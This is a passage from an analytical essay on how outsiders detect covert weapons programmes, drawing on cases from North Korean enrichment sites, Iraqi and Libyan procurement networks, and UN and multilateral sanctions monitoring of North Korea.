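North Korea chose centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. In November 2010 it showed a centrifuge plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Hecker had expected a couple of dozen machines, but the plant had about 2,000. It stood inside Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear complex. IAEA inspectors had lost access to the country in 2009.

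An older plant may already have been running near Pyongyang. North Korea began building it in 2001, about a kilometre from the main road between the capital and the port of Nampo, and finished the exterior by January 2003. An American intelligence source quoted in The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018) said that the United States noticed the construction in 2007 and did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010.

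Researchers outside government found the North Korean site in 2018. According to the Middlebury Institute, a university centre in California, a team led by Lewis began searching after the *Washington Post* mentioned a covert site called something like "Kangsong". A later report gave the name as Kangson, an old name for the industrial town of Chollima, which narrowed the search from the whole country to that town. The team examined the large facilities in the area and found only one that North Korean propaganda had never shown a leader visiting. Its main hall was 50 by 110 metres, a wall about a kilometre long surrounded the site, and the roof was free of snow in eight winter images while nearby roofs were white. A US government source then confirmed the match to The Diplomat.

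Lewis cautioned that the images did not show whether the building was an enrichment plant. Two years later, 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, published *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), which argued that the building was probably a machine workshop. It noted that the building lacked the air conditioning units that centrifuges need. A plant working at full capacity should have received or sent 40 to 60 large uranium cylinders a year, but the governments monitoring the site had reported none. The windows also suggested a heavy upper floor, which would be odd in a centrifuge hall.

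These objections were sensible but seem to have been wrong. In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting centrifuges, and NK News' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* reported that researchers had matched the setting to Kangson. The IAEA now describes Kangson as an enrichment site. The argument about floors also looks weaker, because photographs from a newer plant at Yongbyon show centrifuges upstairs and downstairs. Specialists had studied the Kangson building for years and disagreed about its purpose until North Korea released pictures of what appears to be the inside.

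Outside observers suspected that newer plant much sooner. In June 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that a building under construction at Yongbyon had dimensions and features similar to Kangson's. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant At Yongbyon?*, matched the description to a site they were already monitoring, where a roof covered the central hall by April 2025. In April 2026 an American think tank noted that the finished building had generators, fuel tanks and cooling units (Euronews, 2026). Grossi expected the country's enrichment capacity to increase significantly but said the increase was hard to calculate without a visit.

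North Korea then published photographs of Kim touring the plant in June 2026. The IAEA compared them with satellite images taken during construction and concluded that the plant was a second enrichment facility at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). Work on an extension to Yongbyon's original enrichment plant began in mid-September, and the exterior was complete by late October. Grossi announced the work in November, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

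Kangson was publicly identified 17 years after construction began, while outsiders flagged the newer plant before it was finished. Analysts now had a known design to compare it with, and the plant stood in a complex they were already watching. Neither advantage would help much in detecting the first factory of an unfamiliar kind in an ordinary industrial district.

Governments may also know about plants that are barely mentioned in public. In March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told parliament that North Korea had another enrichment site at Kusong. The United States then reportedly restricted some of the satellite intelligence it shares with Seoul (The Standard, *US limits intel sharing on North Korea over Seoul comments*). Chung's ministry said the remark was based on published research (The Star, *South Korea says not aware of US protest over minister's remarks*,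 2026). If it drew on US intelligence instead, the United States had identified Kusong without saying so, and dates of public discovery can exaggerate how long a site stayed hidden from rival governments.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union hid a weapons programme with a larger workforce than Iraq's. After signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, it expanded its own biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian work on vaccines and other biotechnology. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, and outsiders could see many of its buildings without knowing what they were for.

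In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued about the cause for years. Western governments understood the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, reached the United States in 1992 and told the Americans much more.

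### The false alarm over Iraq in 2003

After 1991, analysts knew they had badly underestimated Iraq, so they found innocent explanations of its behaviour harder to accept. The October 2002 revision of Albright's report shows how the situation looked to an experienced former inspector. Iraq had hidden documents, kept its nuclear teams together in implausible civilian jobs and been without inspectors since 1998. Albright was deeply worried that Iraq might be making steady progress towards a bomb, but acknowledged that no evidence had emerged of it buying bomb material abroad.

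The US intelligence community went further that month and judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied partly on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges but were really for artillery rockets. The case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended heavily on an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted inventing the story. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme by the time the United States and its allies invaded the following March. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that it had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991.

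Analysts had good evidence that Iraq had the knowledge and staff for a weapons programme, and a habit of concealment. But these were all left over from an earlier programme, so they did not show whether it was still active. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors did not show this either, and Coe and Vaynman trace it partly to the government's fear of being overthrown.

Insiders identified Iraq's electromagnetic project and the Soviet biological programme when remote sensors could not, but the Curveball case is a reason to treat such accounts with caution, because a false one can do great damage. In 1991 the inspectors could check the engineer's claims against transformers, buildings and a convoy of magnets. American analysts never questioned Curveball directly before the war, and they had no laboratory to check his story against.

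### How often intelligence agencies are right

Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, compared how accurately American, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science site, Bollfrass reports that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while West and East German estimates were right half the time. Agencies were much more likely to underestimate a programme's progress than to overestimate it. Since the 1960s, underestimates have been ten times as common, though Iraq in 2003 was a major exception.

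A high accuracy rate is easier to achieve than it sounds, because most countries are not building a bomb. If 5 of 100 countries had secret programmes, an analyst who always answered "no" would be right 95 per cent of the time but miss all five. The agencies Bollfrass studied clearly did better than this, but their overall accuracy rate is a poor measure of their ability to find hidden programmes.

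His finding that assessments were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes bears more directly on the sceptical argument. Such programmes give observers more to see but are also easier to misunderstand, and collecting more information did not seem to make up for the complexity. Assessments were also worse for programmes that depended on imports, although supply chains ought to be easy to follow. British and American intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan buying equipment abroad and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Strict IAEA inspections tended to go with better assessments, even when inspectors checked only declared sites.

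Agencies have also made the opposite mistake and overestimated countries' interest in nuclear weapons. The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* covers 199 testable judgments in American intelligence estimates from 1957 to 1966, many of them about whether a country would seek nuclear weapons. Only 39 per cent were right in 1957 and 56 per cent in 1958. The most common error in those years was predicting that countries such as Italy, Japan and Sweden would want the weapons when they turned out not to. Accuracy rose to 92 per cent in 1960 and was above 80 per cent in 1961 and 1963. A comparable estimate from 1974 was 89 per cent accurate.

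The appendix gives good reasons to doubt that better satellites explain the improvement, even though the first American spy satellites arrived just before it. Those satellites mostly photographed programmes in countries such as China, India and Israel, while the gains came largely from judgments about American allies. Pictures of India's nuclear sites did little to help analysts decide whether India would build a bomb. The figures leave out another 54 judgments that were too vague to score.

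The political scientist Alexander Montgomery stresses overestimation more. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, Montgomery examined American assessments of 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons and found that the United States had overestimated nine of them, including Libya, Iran and North Korea. He argues that existing policy often distorts the analysis, and that warnings about North Korea grew more alarming as relations worsened. In 2010 he doubted the claim that North Korea had a developed centrifuge programme, but Hecker saw the 2,000 centrifuges that November. Montgomery's earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), called the American record uneven, with errors in both directions.

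The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they count different things. Bollfrass counts individual estimates, so a country that appears in many reports is counted many times, while Montgomery counts countries, all of them already under suspicion. The early American estimates were mostly about intentions. An agency can exaggerate how soon a country will have a bomb and still not know where its main plant is. None of these studies measures the share of hidden plants that outsiders identify before they start working, which matters most for a secret buildup. Of the three hidden nuclear plants described here that their builders did not choose to reveal, outsiders identified only Al Kibar before it began to operate.

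### Programmes that nobody found

Any count of secret weapons programmes leaves out those that stayed secret. *A look at how countries go nuclear, and why some do not* (Dizikes, 2022) reports the political scientist Vipin Narang's finding that most states that try to build a bomb in secret get caught. Narang names South Africa as the only one to have succeeded. Its government built a handful of bombs in the 1980s, dismantled them and disclosed the programme in March 1993. The United States had suspected a programme but knew little about it.

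South Africa appears in the count as a success because its government confessed. If it had dismantled the bombs and kept quiet, researchers might still list it as a country with suspicious facilities. A state that abandoned a smaller project without telling anyone might not be listed at all. According to RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), American officials knew that Iraq, South Africa and India were interested in nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but not how far they had got. They learned of India's 1998 test from CNN.

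Missing cases also distort estimates of how long secrets last. Suppose 100 programmes had started fifteen years ago, each with an exposure rate of 0.1 a year. About 22 would still be hidden. The 78 known ones would have stayed hidden for an average of 5.7 years, although the true average at that exposure rate is ten. Anyone who studied only the known cases would conclude that programmes are discovered almost twice as fast as they are.

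The first four projects in the table give a very crude exposure rate. Using the 2010 date for Kangson, they stayed hidden for a combined total of about 40 years, and all four were discovered, which gives a rate of 0.1 discoveries per hidden year. At that rate, the hypothetical drone plant would have about an 86 per cent chance of staying hidden for the eighteen months it needs. Leaving out programmes that nobody found biases the rate upwards, but using these four biases it downwards, because they are famous partly for staying hidden so long. All four also belonged to governments that controlled their own police and borders, a protection that a company hiding from its own state would lack.

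## Procurement trails from Iraq's missiles to Libya's centrifuges

Few secret weapons projects can make everything they need, and each purchase leaves evidence with people the project does not control. The supplier receives a specification listing the part's size, material and tolerances. Exporters of goods on a control list must apply for a licence and may have to submit an end-user statement naming the buyer and intended use. Banks keep records of the payment, and shipping papers list the route and declared contents. Engineers who install a machine see the factory around it and may tell someone.

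Until the mid-1980s, Iraq had little reason to worry about leaving a procurement trail. It opened accounts in foreign banks, signed contracts directly with suppliers and let them handle the shipping. According to the United Nations (2005), no international controls covered missile technology or dual-use chemical and biological goods at the time.

As controls tightened, buyers took more care over what their orders revealed. Davis and Kay found that Iraq ordered the huge iron cores for its uranium separators from Europe as crude castings and machined them to their final shape at home. It rejected another enrichment method, gaseous diffusion, partly because it expected the purchases to attract attention. Iraq also needed maraging steel, a very strong alloy, for its centrifuges. A middleman found an Austrian supplier, and the two apparently described the shipment as "tool steel". Austria's rules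 did not require a licence for it, and the supplier thought the customer was Pakistan, according to exportcontrols.info, a website on illicit nuclear procurement.

Most such goods have harmless uses, so the combination is usually more revealing than any one item. Suppose the secret weapons plant in the earlier example, one of 100,000 industrial buildings, buys five kinds of goods, each of which one in five ordinary factories also buys. An analyst who knows about only one kind of purchase has about 20,000 harmless factories to rule out, but one who knows about all five has only about 32 if the purchases are independent. A builder who buys each kind through a separate front company can bring the number back up to 20,000, unless someone connects the companies. Real purchases are not independent, because a factory that buys motors often buys batteries too, so more than 32 harmless factories would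 buy all five.

### The Condor II missile

In 1984 or 1985 Iraq joined Egypt and Argentina in developing a two-stage missile with a range of about 1,000 kilometres, according to FAS's *Badr-2000 Project 395 Condor II*. Argentina called it Condor II and its partners called it the Badr-2000. Iraq provided the money, Egypt helped Argentina buy the technology, and Western arms companies also helped, according to NTI's *Iraq Missile Overview*. Because Argentina was buying technology for the project, anyone watching only Iraq's imports would have missed many of the purchases.

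The project drew attention in 1988. News spread that the German company MBB had made warheads for it. In June, American customs officers arrested Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California, over a shipment to Egypt of a carbon material used in missile nozzles and nose cones. Egypt and Argentina later abandoned the missile under American pressure.

Iraq had more success with the al-Husayn, a Soviet Scud missile modified to fly further. According to the Washington Institute, UN inspectors believed that Iraq began studying the modification in late 1986 and was producing three missiles a day by April 1988. The institute reports that Iraq never completed the Badr-2000. Iraq already owned Scuds to modify, whereas the Condor needed new technology from companies that foreign governments could investigate.

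### Matrix Churchill's machine tools

By 1987 Iraqi agents were secretly buying shares in European engineering companies. That July they bought half of the German firm H+H Metalform, a purchase that German prosecutors discovered only by accident in the early 1990s. In October a company under Iraqi control bought the British toolmaker soon renamed Matrix Churchill. The Atlanta branch of an Italian state bank lent Iraq $2.16 billion without authorisation from Rome, and the wider network used this cheap credit for many of its purchases.

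Matrix Churchill made computer-controlled lathes, which can shape parts for cars or artillery shells. It told the British government that the lathes it was sending to Iraq were for civilian use. But according to exportcontrols.info's *Matrix Churchill Group*, a British intelligence officer later testified that the software and cutting tools supplied with them were specific to arms manufacture.

British officials knew about this trade by August 1987, when an intelligence report described Iraq's purchases of machinery for making arms. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the report drew on British businessmen who had visited two large Iraqi arms plants. The Independent reported that it reached the Department of Trade and Industry. Intelligence reports also gave annual production targets for the Nassr works, one of the lathes' destinations, including 10,000 missiles and 150,000 artillery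 shells. Robin Cook, a Labour politician, read the figures to Parliament (Hansard, 1996). Paul Henderson, Matrix Churchill's managing director, and his colleague Mark Gutteridge supplied British intelligence with information and drawings.

Sir Richard Scott, a senior judge, spent more than three years investigating why the government had approved the exports anyway. Guidelines dating from 1984 barred defence equipment that would significantly increase either side's ability to prolong the Iran–Iraq war. After the ceasefire of August 1988, junior ministers wanted British companies to benefit from the peace and agreed to apply a looser rule. According to extracts from Scott's report in The Independent's *The secret shift in arms sales policy concealed by ministers*, they did not announce it mainly because they feared strong public opposition. In December 1988, a briefing for a defence minister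 valued the lathes at £16.5 million and noted intelligence that they were for making shells and missiles.

Officials also favoured approval because they wanted to protect their sources and learn more about Iraq's arms industry. A refusal might have ended both the trade and the information. They expected other European countries to take any business Britain refused, and they did not realise how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced.

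Some of the failure was clerical. Officials handled about 76,000 export licence applications in 1988–89. The Independent's *'Muddled' communications that left officials in the dark* (1996) reported that some licensing officials could not read intelligence reports for long periods because they had not yet received security clearance.

Scott's findings left open how much blame ministers deserved. In February 1989, William Waldegrave, then a Foreign Office minister, received a minute giving a general warning that Iraq intended to use Matrix Churchill to equip munitions factories. Scott nevertheless concluded that Waldegrave would have opposed the licences if he had known the true state of the intelligence about the machines, a finding quoted in HM Treasury's *Scott Clears Waldegrave of Intent to Mislead* (1996). On the day Scott reported, Cook quoted another passage, in which Scott called the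 intelligence so strong that insisting the tools might be for civilian use amounted to turning a blind eye (Hansard, 1996).

American officials handled a similar warning no better. In February 1990 the State Department told nine countries that Iraq, and the Nassr works in particular, was seeking carbon and glass fibre technology for possible use in missiles and uranium enrichment. A few months later the Commerce Department decided that an Iraqi organisation known as a front for the missile programme could buy glass fibre technology without a specific licence. The department asked for a letter promising that Iraq would not pass the technology to certain countries, including the Soviet Union.

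By the end of 1992 UN inspectors had found 150 Matrix Churchill machine tools in Iraq, including 50 in the missile programme, and were looking for another 100. Few if any had been part of Iraq's centrifuge work before the war. But the inspectors assessed 15 at major sites and judged 13 key or useful for making centrifuge parts. Matrix Churchill had made more than 600 centrifuge components to Iraqi drawings in its own workshops.

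British customs officers, who did not know that ministers had relaxed the rules, investigated Henderson and two other executives for deceiving the government about the exports. The executives' trial collapsed in November 1992, after the former trade minister Alan Clark gave evidence and documents showed how much the government had known. Henderson had been an informant, and his prosecution is unlikely to have encouraged other suppliers to come forward.

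### Project Babylon

Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, was designing a gun for Iraq with a barrel so long that several factories had to make it in sections. Iraq described the sections as industrial pipes in its orders.

Suppliers were suspicious from the start. In June 1988 Rex Bayliss of Walter Somers, a forging company in the English Midlands, and the local MP, Sir Hal Miller, told two ministries about an order for unusual tubes. A Security Service note dated 5 July recorded a similar warning that Bull's company had asked a firm for steel tubes 605 millimetres wide and up to 12 metres long without naming the customer or explaining their use. A Ministry of Defence scientist thought the tubes might be pressure vessels or gun barrels.

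The trade department decided that the tubes did not need export licences. It kept no written record of what Miller and Bayliss had told it or of its advice to Walter Somers, so its licensing staff could not connect that order with another at Sheffield Forgemasters. The intelligence services knew about the gun by September 1989, and customs officers seized barrel sections at Teesport in April 1990. The trade secretary then told Parliament that the government had "recently" become aware of the project. Scott found that this stretched the meaning of "recently" well beyond what the facts allowed, according to The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure*.

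This case comes closest to confirming that imports expose a buildup, because the parts were so odd that their makers asked questions. Even so, 22 months passed between the first warning and the seizure, longer than the 18 months the hypothetical drone plant needs. David James, the chairman of Walter Somers's former parent company, told Scott that he had helped end a year-long search for the gun, and that he had arranged for up to 1,000 documents to leave a factory overnight so that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, could photograph them. Officials might not have needed the search if they had compared the tube orders in 1988.

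### Libya buys a centrifuge plant

Libya tried to buy almost its whole enrichment programme from the network run by A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's centrifuge work. Khan had already sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran. In the mid-1990s, Libya ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which required about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*.

The network divided the work among roughly half a dozen main workshops, Dawn reported. A factory in Malaysia machined many of the centrifuge parts, and a South African workshop built the system to operate 1,000 centrifuges. Dubai was the transit point. Staff at each workshop could see only part of the order, but the order's size made the network harder to hide. According to openDemocracy, the network's expansion to supply Libya was one reason Western intelligence realised how dangerous Khan was.

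By April 2000 British intelligence believed Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya, according to Lord Butler's 2004 intelligence review. The CIA later got inside the Malaysian factory, where one of the network's operatives supervised production. In August 2003 it learned of five containers of centrifuge parts leaving Malaysia and tracked them to Dubai. Someone there relabelled them "used machinery" and moved them to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, according to a press report reproduced in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*.

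American officials had the ship diverted to Taranto in southern Italy with the help of the German government and the shipping company. Officials boarded it in early October, when it was less than two days from Libya. HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reported that the cargo was not on the ship's manifest.

Accounts differ on when the tracking began. American officials told reporters that they had discovered the cargo in late September. In an article quoted by Intel Today's *Libyan Nuke Program Was CIA-MI6 Sting Op* (2017), the journalist Judith Miller wrote that the Americans had followed the ship for nearly a year. That seems too long, since the cargo left Malaysia only in August, but the intelligence agencies had certainly followed the network for much longer.

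It is disputed whether the agencies should have acted sooner. An early arrest might have stopped one supplier and warned the others, and Washington needed strong evidence to persuade Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, to move against a national hero. But the nonproliferation expert George Perkovich said in the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, "I don't see what was gained by waiting." Khan continued to trade while the agencies watched, and the intercepted cargo was the Malaysian factory's fourth shipment.

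The agencies missed a container of centrifuge parts even though they had a source inside the factory. According to the Mail & Guardian, UN inspectors found that these additional parts from Malaysia had reached Libya in March 2004, three months after it publicly gave up its weapons programmes.

### How much imports gave away

| Purchases | Early warning | Stopped | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
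| Iraq's machine tools | August 1987, from businessmen and other sources | August 1990, by a UN embargo | 3 years |
| Project Babylon | June 1988, from suppliers | April 1990, by customs | 22 months |
| Libya's centrifuges | April 2000, from intelligence | October 2003, by interception | 3½ years |

In all three cases, governments knew about the purchases well before the buildup was complete, so imports helped with detection but much less with timely warning. Some of the delay was deliberate, and a government that feared for its survival might act faster. These cases also include only buildups that were discovered.

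Imports also tend to reveal that a programme exists more readily than where it is. Western governments knew before 1991 that Iraq was working on centrifuges, for which it relied on German engineers and European suppliers. They knew far less about its electromagnetic plants, which were built from goods not subject to export controls. Yet Iraq's main centrifuge research site was neither discovered nor bombed during the 1991 war, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*. Such gaps may help explain Bollfrass's finding that intelligence agencies did worse on programmes that depended on imports.

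The quickest success came from asking who owned a company. In 1989 Bull's company and an Iraqi front bought a factory in Northern Ireland that could make carbon fibre parts, then applied for a government grant. British officials identified the shareholders only because of this application. They then blocked the grant, and by September the Iraqi side had decided to sell.

### Motors, batteries and chips

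Drone builders buy from much larger markets. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones in 2025. At that rate, the 10,000 drones that Davidson thought might be enough for a coup are less than a day's supply. If each had four motors, the builder would need 40,000 motors and would probably be a modest customer for a large motor manufacturer.

Ukrainian investigators have documented the parts in Russian drones in detail. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that the V2U, a drone that uses AI to find targets, ran on an Nvidia Jetson Orin module inside a Chinese minicomputer. Both are general-purpose products also suited to robots and industrial cameras. In October 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 496 drones Russia had launched in one night contained 100,688 foreign-made parts. That is exactly 203 per drone, so the total looks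 like a parts list multiplied by the number of drones. Even as an estimate, it shows that many foreign parts still reached Russia more than three years into the war, despite sanctions aimed at stopping them.

These investigations trace captured or crashed drones back to the manufacturers. Until a secret factory's drones are used, there is no wreckage to examine, so investigators would have to start from sales records and work forward. Sanctions monitors sometimes do this, but they usually know which country they are investigating.

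The combination of purchases is also less revealing for drones than it was for centrifuges. A company secretly making weapons would buy motors, batteries, flight controllers and cameras, but so would one making crop sprayers. Explosives and fuses would stand out, but the weapons maker might not need them until late in the project. It could also write its own targeting software, whereas Iraq had to order special software and cutting tools from Coventry.

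Quantities are a better clue. A company that imports 40,000 motors and sells only 1,000 four-motor drones has 36,000 motors to account for. A tax inspector who checked its stockroom could notice the gap, but customs officers who see only the imports could not. The inspector would also need a reason to visit, and a motor distributor is less likely to give them one than a forge asked to make a 12-metre tube for an unnamed customer.

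## How sanctions monitors track North Korea

A team of investigators tracked North Korea's trade for almost fifteen years while the country was still building weapons, and published its findings. By contrast, much of the evidence about Iraq's and Libya's purchases came out only after their weapons programmes had ended.

The UN Security Council created this team, the Panel of Experts, in June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test. According to the UN, the founding resolution provided for seven experts, appointed for a year, to gather and analyse information on how countries were applying the sanctions. The Council renewed the mandate every year and later added an eighth expert. In the renewal announced by the UN (2018), the Council asked for a midterm report by September and a final one by the following March.

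The experts could not search ships or force anyone to answer their letters, so they relied on governments, which had to report any banned cargo they seized, and on commercial satellite images, company registers and correspondence with banks and traders. They also used tracking data from the transmitters that most large ships carry to broadcast their identity and position. Each of these ships also has a registration number that should stay with the hull for life.

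Seized goods were often the first lead. In July 2016 authorities intercepted 45 boxes of encrypted military radios and accessories on their way to Eritrea. Malaysiakini reported that the seller was Glocom, a Malaysian front company. According to 38 North's *A Familiar Story* (2017), the Panel and Reuters traced the business to Pan Systems, a Pyongyang company, and found that North Korean intelligence controlled it through front companies in Malaysia and Singapore. Two years later the Panel found Glocom still operating.

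### A tanker using another ship's identity

In 2017 the Security Council limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. Tankers began delivering more than that by transferring fuel from ship to ship at sea. The UN Panel of Experts' annual report, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2019), traces one such delivery in detail.

On 11 November 2018 a government told the Panel that it suspected the tanker Yuk Tung of taking on fuel in the East China Sea two weeks earlier, and supplied a picture. The Council's sanctions committee had banned the Yuk Tung from every port in the world that March, after the ship supplied a North Korean tanker. But the ship in the picture had the name Maika painted on it, and tracking data showed a Panamanian ship of that name.

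The Panel found that the registration number the Maika was broadcasting belonged to a different tanker, the Hika, which was anchored off West Africa, more than 7,000 miles away, when the broadcasts began. Scrapping records showed that the Hika then sailed to a breaker's yard in Bangladesh and ran aground there on 9 October, 19 days before the fuel transfer. So the ship in the East China Sea could not have been the Hika. The two tankers were sister ships, built in the same year to the same design, so even a careful observer might have confused them. A second government compared images of the Yuk Tung from before and after the ban and found that someone had removed the letters "YT" from its funnel and changed the name on its stern.

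The Panel then traced the sale. Hin Leong, a leading oil trader in Singapore, had agreed to supply the fuel to Yuantai, another Singapore company. People claiming to represent a firm registered in Belize had approached Yuantai and later produced papers naming a building materials company in the United Arab Emirates as the customer. Both Singapore companies opened their records to the Panel. The Belize firm, whose address appeared to be inside a Taiwanese shipyard, did not reply to the Panel.

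The ship's ownership was just as hard to establish. Its registration papers, apparently from Equatorial Guinea, listed a Seychelles company as the owner. That company's correspondence address led to a ship manager in Taiwan, which said it had set up the company for a "Mr. Lai" and was no longer in contact with him. Equatorial Guinea never answered the Panel's question about whether the papers were forged.

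The Panel had identified the ship, the method and most of the companies, but not the people who organised the delivery. The delivery was worth $5.7 million, and its 57,623 barrels made up nearly 12 per cent of the annual limit.

The Panel sent its findings to the sanctions committee on 1 February 2019, 82 days after the tip. That would be fast enough to warn of an eighteen-month buildup in time. However, the Yuk Tung had been broadcasting a false identity since at least May 2018, and no tracking service, bank, insurer or shipping registry had raised an alarm. Commercial databases held much of the evidence, but nobody put it together until a government provided the tip.

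### How much depended on governments

In 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024), a former coordinator of the Panel writes that many of its investigations started from "sanitized" intelligence, which governments had edited so that it was safe to share. The experts corroborated it before publishing. Governments also told the Panel where to look. In November 2018, one reported that North Korea was using about 23 tankers for illegal transfers and that six of them made half the transfers.

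The Panel could not always reach a finding from such material. By mid-August 2018 the United States had counted at least 148 tanker deliveries that year. It estimated their volume under three scenarios, one of which assumed that the tankers were only a third full, and concluded that North Korea had imported far more than the limit. Russia replied that officially reported deliveries were still below the limit, and called the American information "fragmentary". The Panel wrote that it lacked definitive evidence of a breach, yet in the summary of the same report it wrote that North Korea was flouting the limit and had made the latest sanctions ineffective. The two statements are hard to reconcile, perhaps because every expert had to agree to the text.

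The former coordinator blames that rule for much of the Panel's weakness. Russian and Chinese experts used it to keep individual investigations out of the reports, and governments grew less willing to share their best intelligence with a body that might not be able to use it. But the rule also made it harder for Moscow and Beijing to dismiss a finding that their own nationals had signed.

### The Russian veto

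North Korea began shipping ammunition to Russia in September 2023 for its war in Ukraine, and the Panel started to investigate. Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024) notes that the Panel's final report, issued on 7 March 2024, described the investigation as still open. Three weeks later Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained, according to China Daily's *Russia vetoes UN draft resolution on monitoring DPRK sanctions* (2024).

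A joint statement published by Japan's mission to the UN accused Russia of silencing the Panel's reporting on Russia's own violations. Russia's ambassador complained that the Panel relied on Western information. The former coordinator accepts that it did, but says the experts checked what they received and repeatedly asked Russia and China for information, which neither provided.

In April, three of the Panel's experts travelled to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv, and concluded that it was North Korean. *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* (Green, Gowan and Ungar, 2024) describes a farewell breakfast with diplomats before the Panel stopped work on 30 April. Russia could close the investigation, so it had not needed to hide the ammunition shipments from the investigators. The sanctions are still legally binding.

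### The replacement

In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN. Its first, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), appeared almost fifteen months after the Panel's last report. It estimates that Russian ships carried up to 9 million artillery shells and rockets from North Korea in 49 voyages between January and mid-December 2024. North Korea also sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles that year and more than 11,000 troops.

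Readers have little way to check most of these figures, because 19 of the 36 paragraphs of findings credit an unnamed "MSMT participating state". One figure can be compared with an outside estimate. The Open Source Centre, a research group that uses public information, estimated that Russian ships delivered 4.2 to 5.8 million munitions between August 2023 and March 2025. The group counted only two calibres, and the government figure is an upper limit, so the estimates may be compatible. But they suggest that observers can be sure a large arms shipment is taking place and still know its size only to within a factor of about two.

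The public evidence on oil is stronger. The Open Source Centre and the BBC used satellite images to count 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian oil terminal between March and October 2024, and estimated that the tankers collected more than a million barrels. The deliveries that governments had reported to the UN for the whole year totaled only about 300,000 barrels.

The team's second report, in October 2025, covered hacking and found that North Korea had stolen at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency between January and September, including $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US government put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion. The October report drew on intelligence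 from private companies as well as governments and public sources, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025).

MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published in September, estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, including some in the drone factories at Alabuga in Russia. They earned the government $450–800 million in 2025. The Security Council had ordered every country to send such workers home by the end of 2019. More than six years after that deadline, the monitors' upper estimate of the workforce was still nearly three times the lower one.

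The new team has better access to intelligence than the Panel had, because its members own the intelligence and Russia cannot block its publication. It has less authority, because nobody has a duty to help it, and North Korea dismisses it as a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). Like the Panel, it lets those it names respond, and it gave 35 countries advance notice of the 2026 report. Its reports have also been narrower. Each has covered one subject, chosen by governments that may prefer not to investigate their friends, whereas the Panel reviewed the whole range of sanctions twice a year.

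The Panel's greater authority helped it less in practice than one might expect. Its former coordinator recalls that in two years in the job, neither the sanctions evaders nor the governments that helped them ever gave a useful answer to a request for information. The Panel's letters worked best on companies with a reputation to protect, such as Hin Leong.

### What the monitoring achieved

Banks and insurers used the names in reports by the UN Panel of Experts to cut off customers. The Panel's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2017) found that governments had kept the ships of one sanctioned North Korean company out of foreign ports, although North Korea then adapted, partly by giving ships false identities. Hin Leong withdrew its vessels from the East China Sea after the Yuk Tung case. Five months before the delivery in that case, the Panel had written to Hin Leong suggesting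 a contract clause that would require buyers to prove where the fuel went, but the company had not adopted it.

Governments did less with the findings. According to the former coordinator, the sanctions committee had taken no concrete action since 2017 on any Panel recommendation about enforcing the sanctions. The committee needs the agreement of all 15 members to act. It did blacklist 30 ships in 2018, so the coordinator's claim presumably excludes cases that governments brought to the committee themselves. The Lloyd's List article *UN calls for more robust monitoring of subterfuge shipping* found that only 14 of the 57 vessels named in one Panel report were under sanctions.

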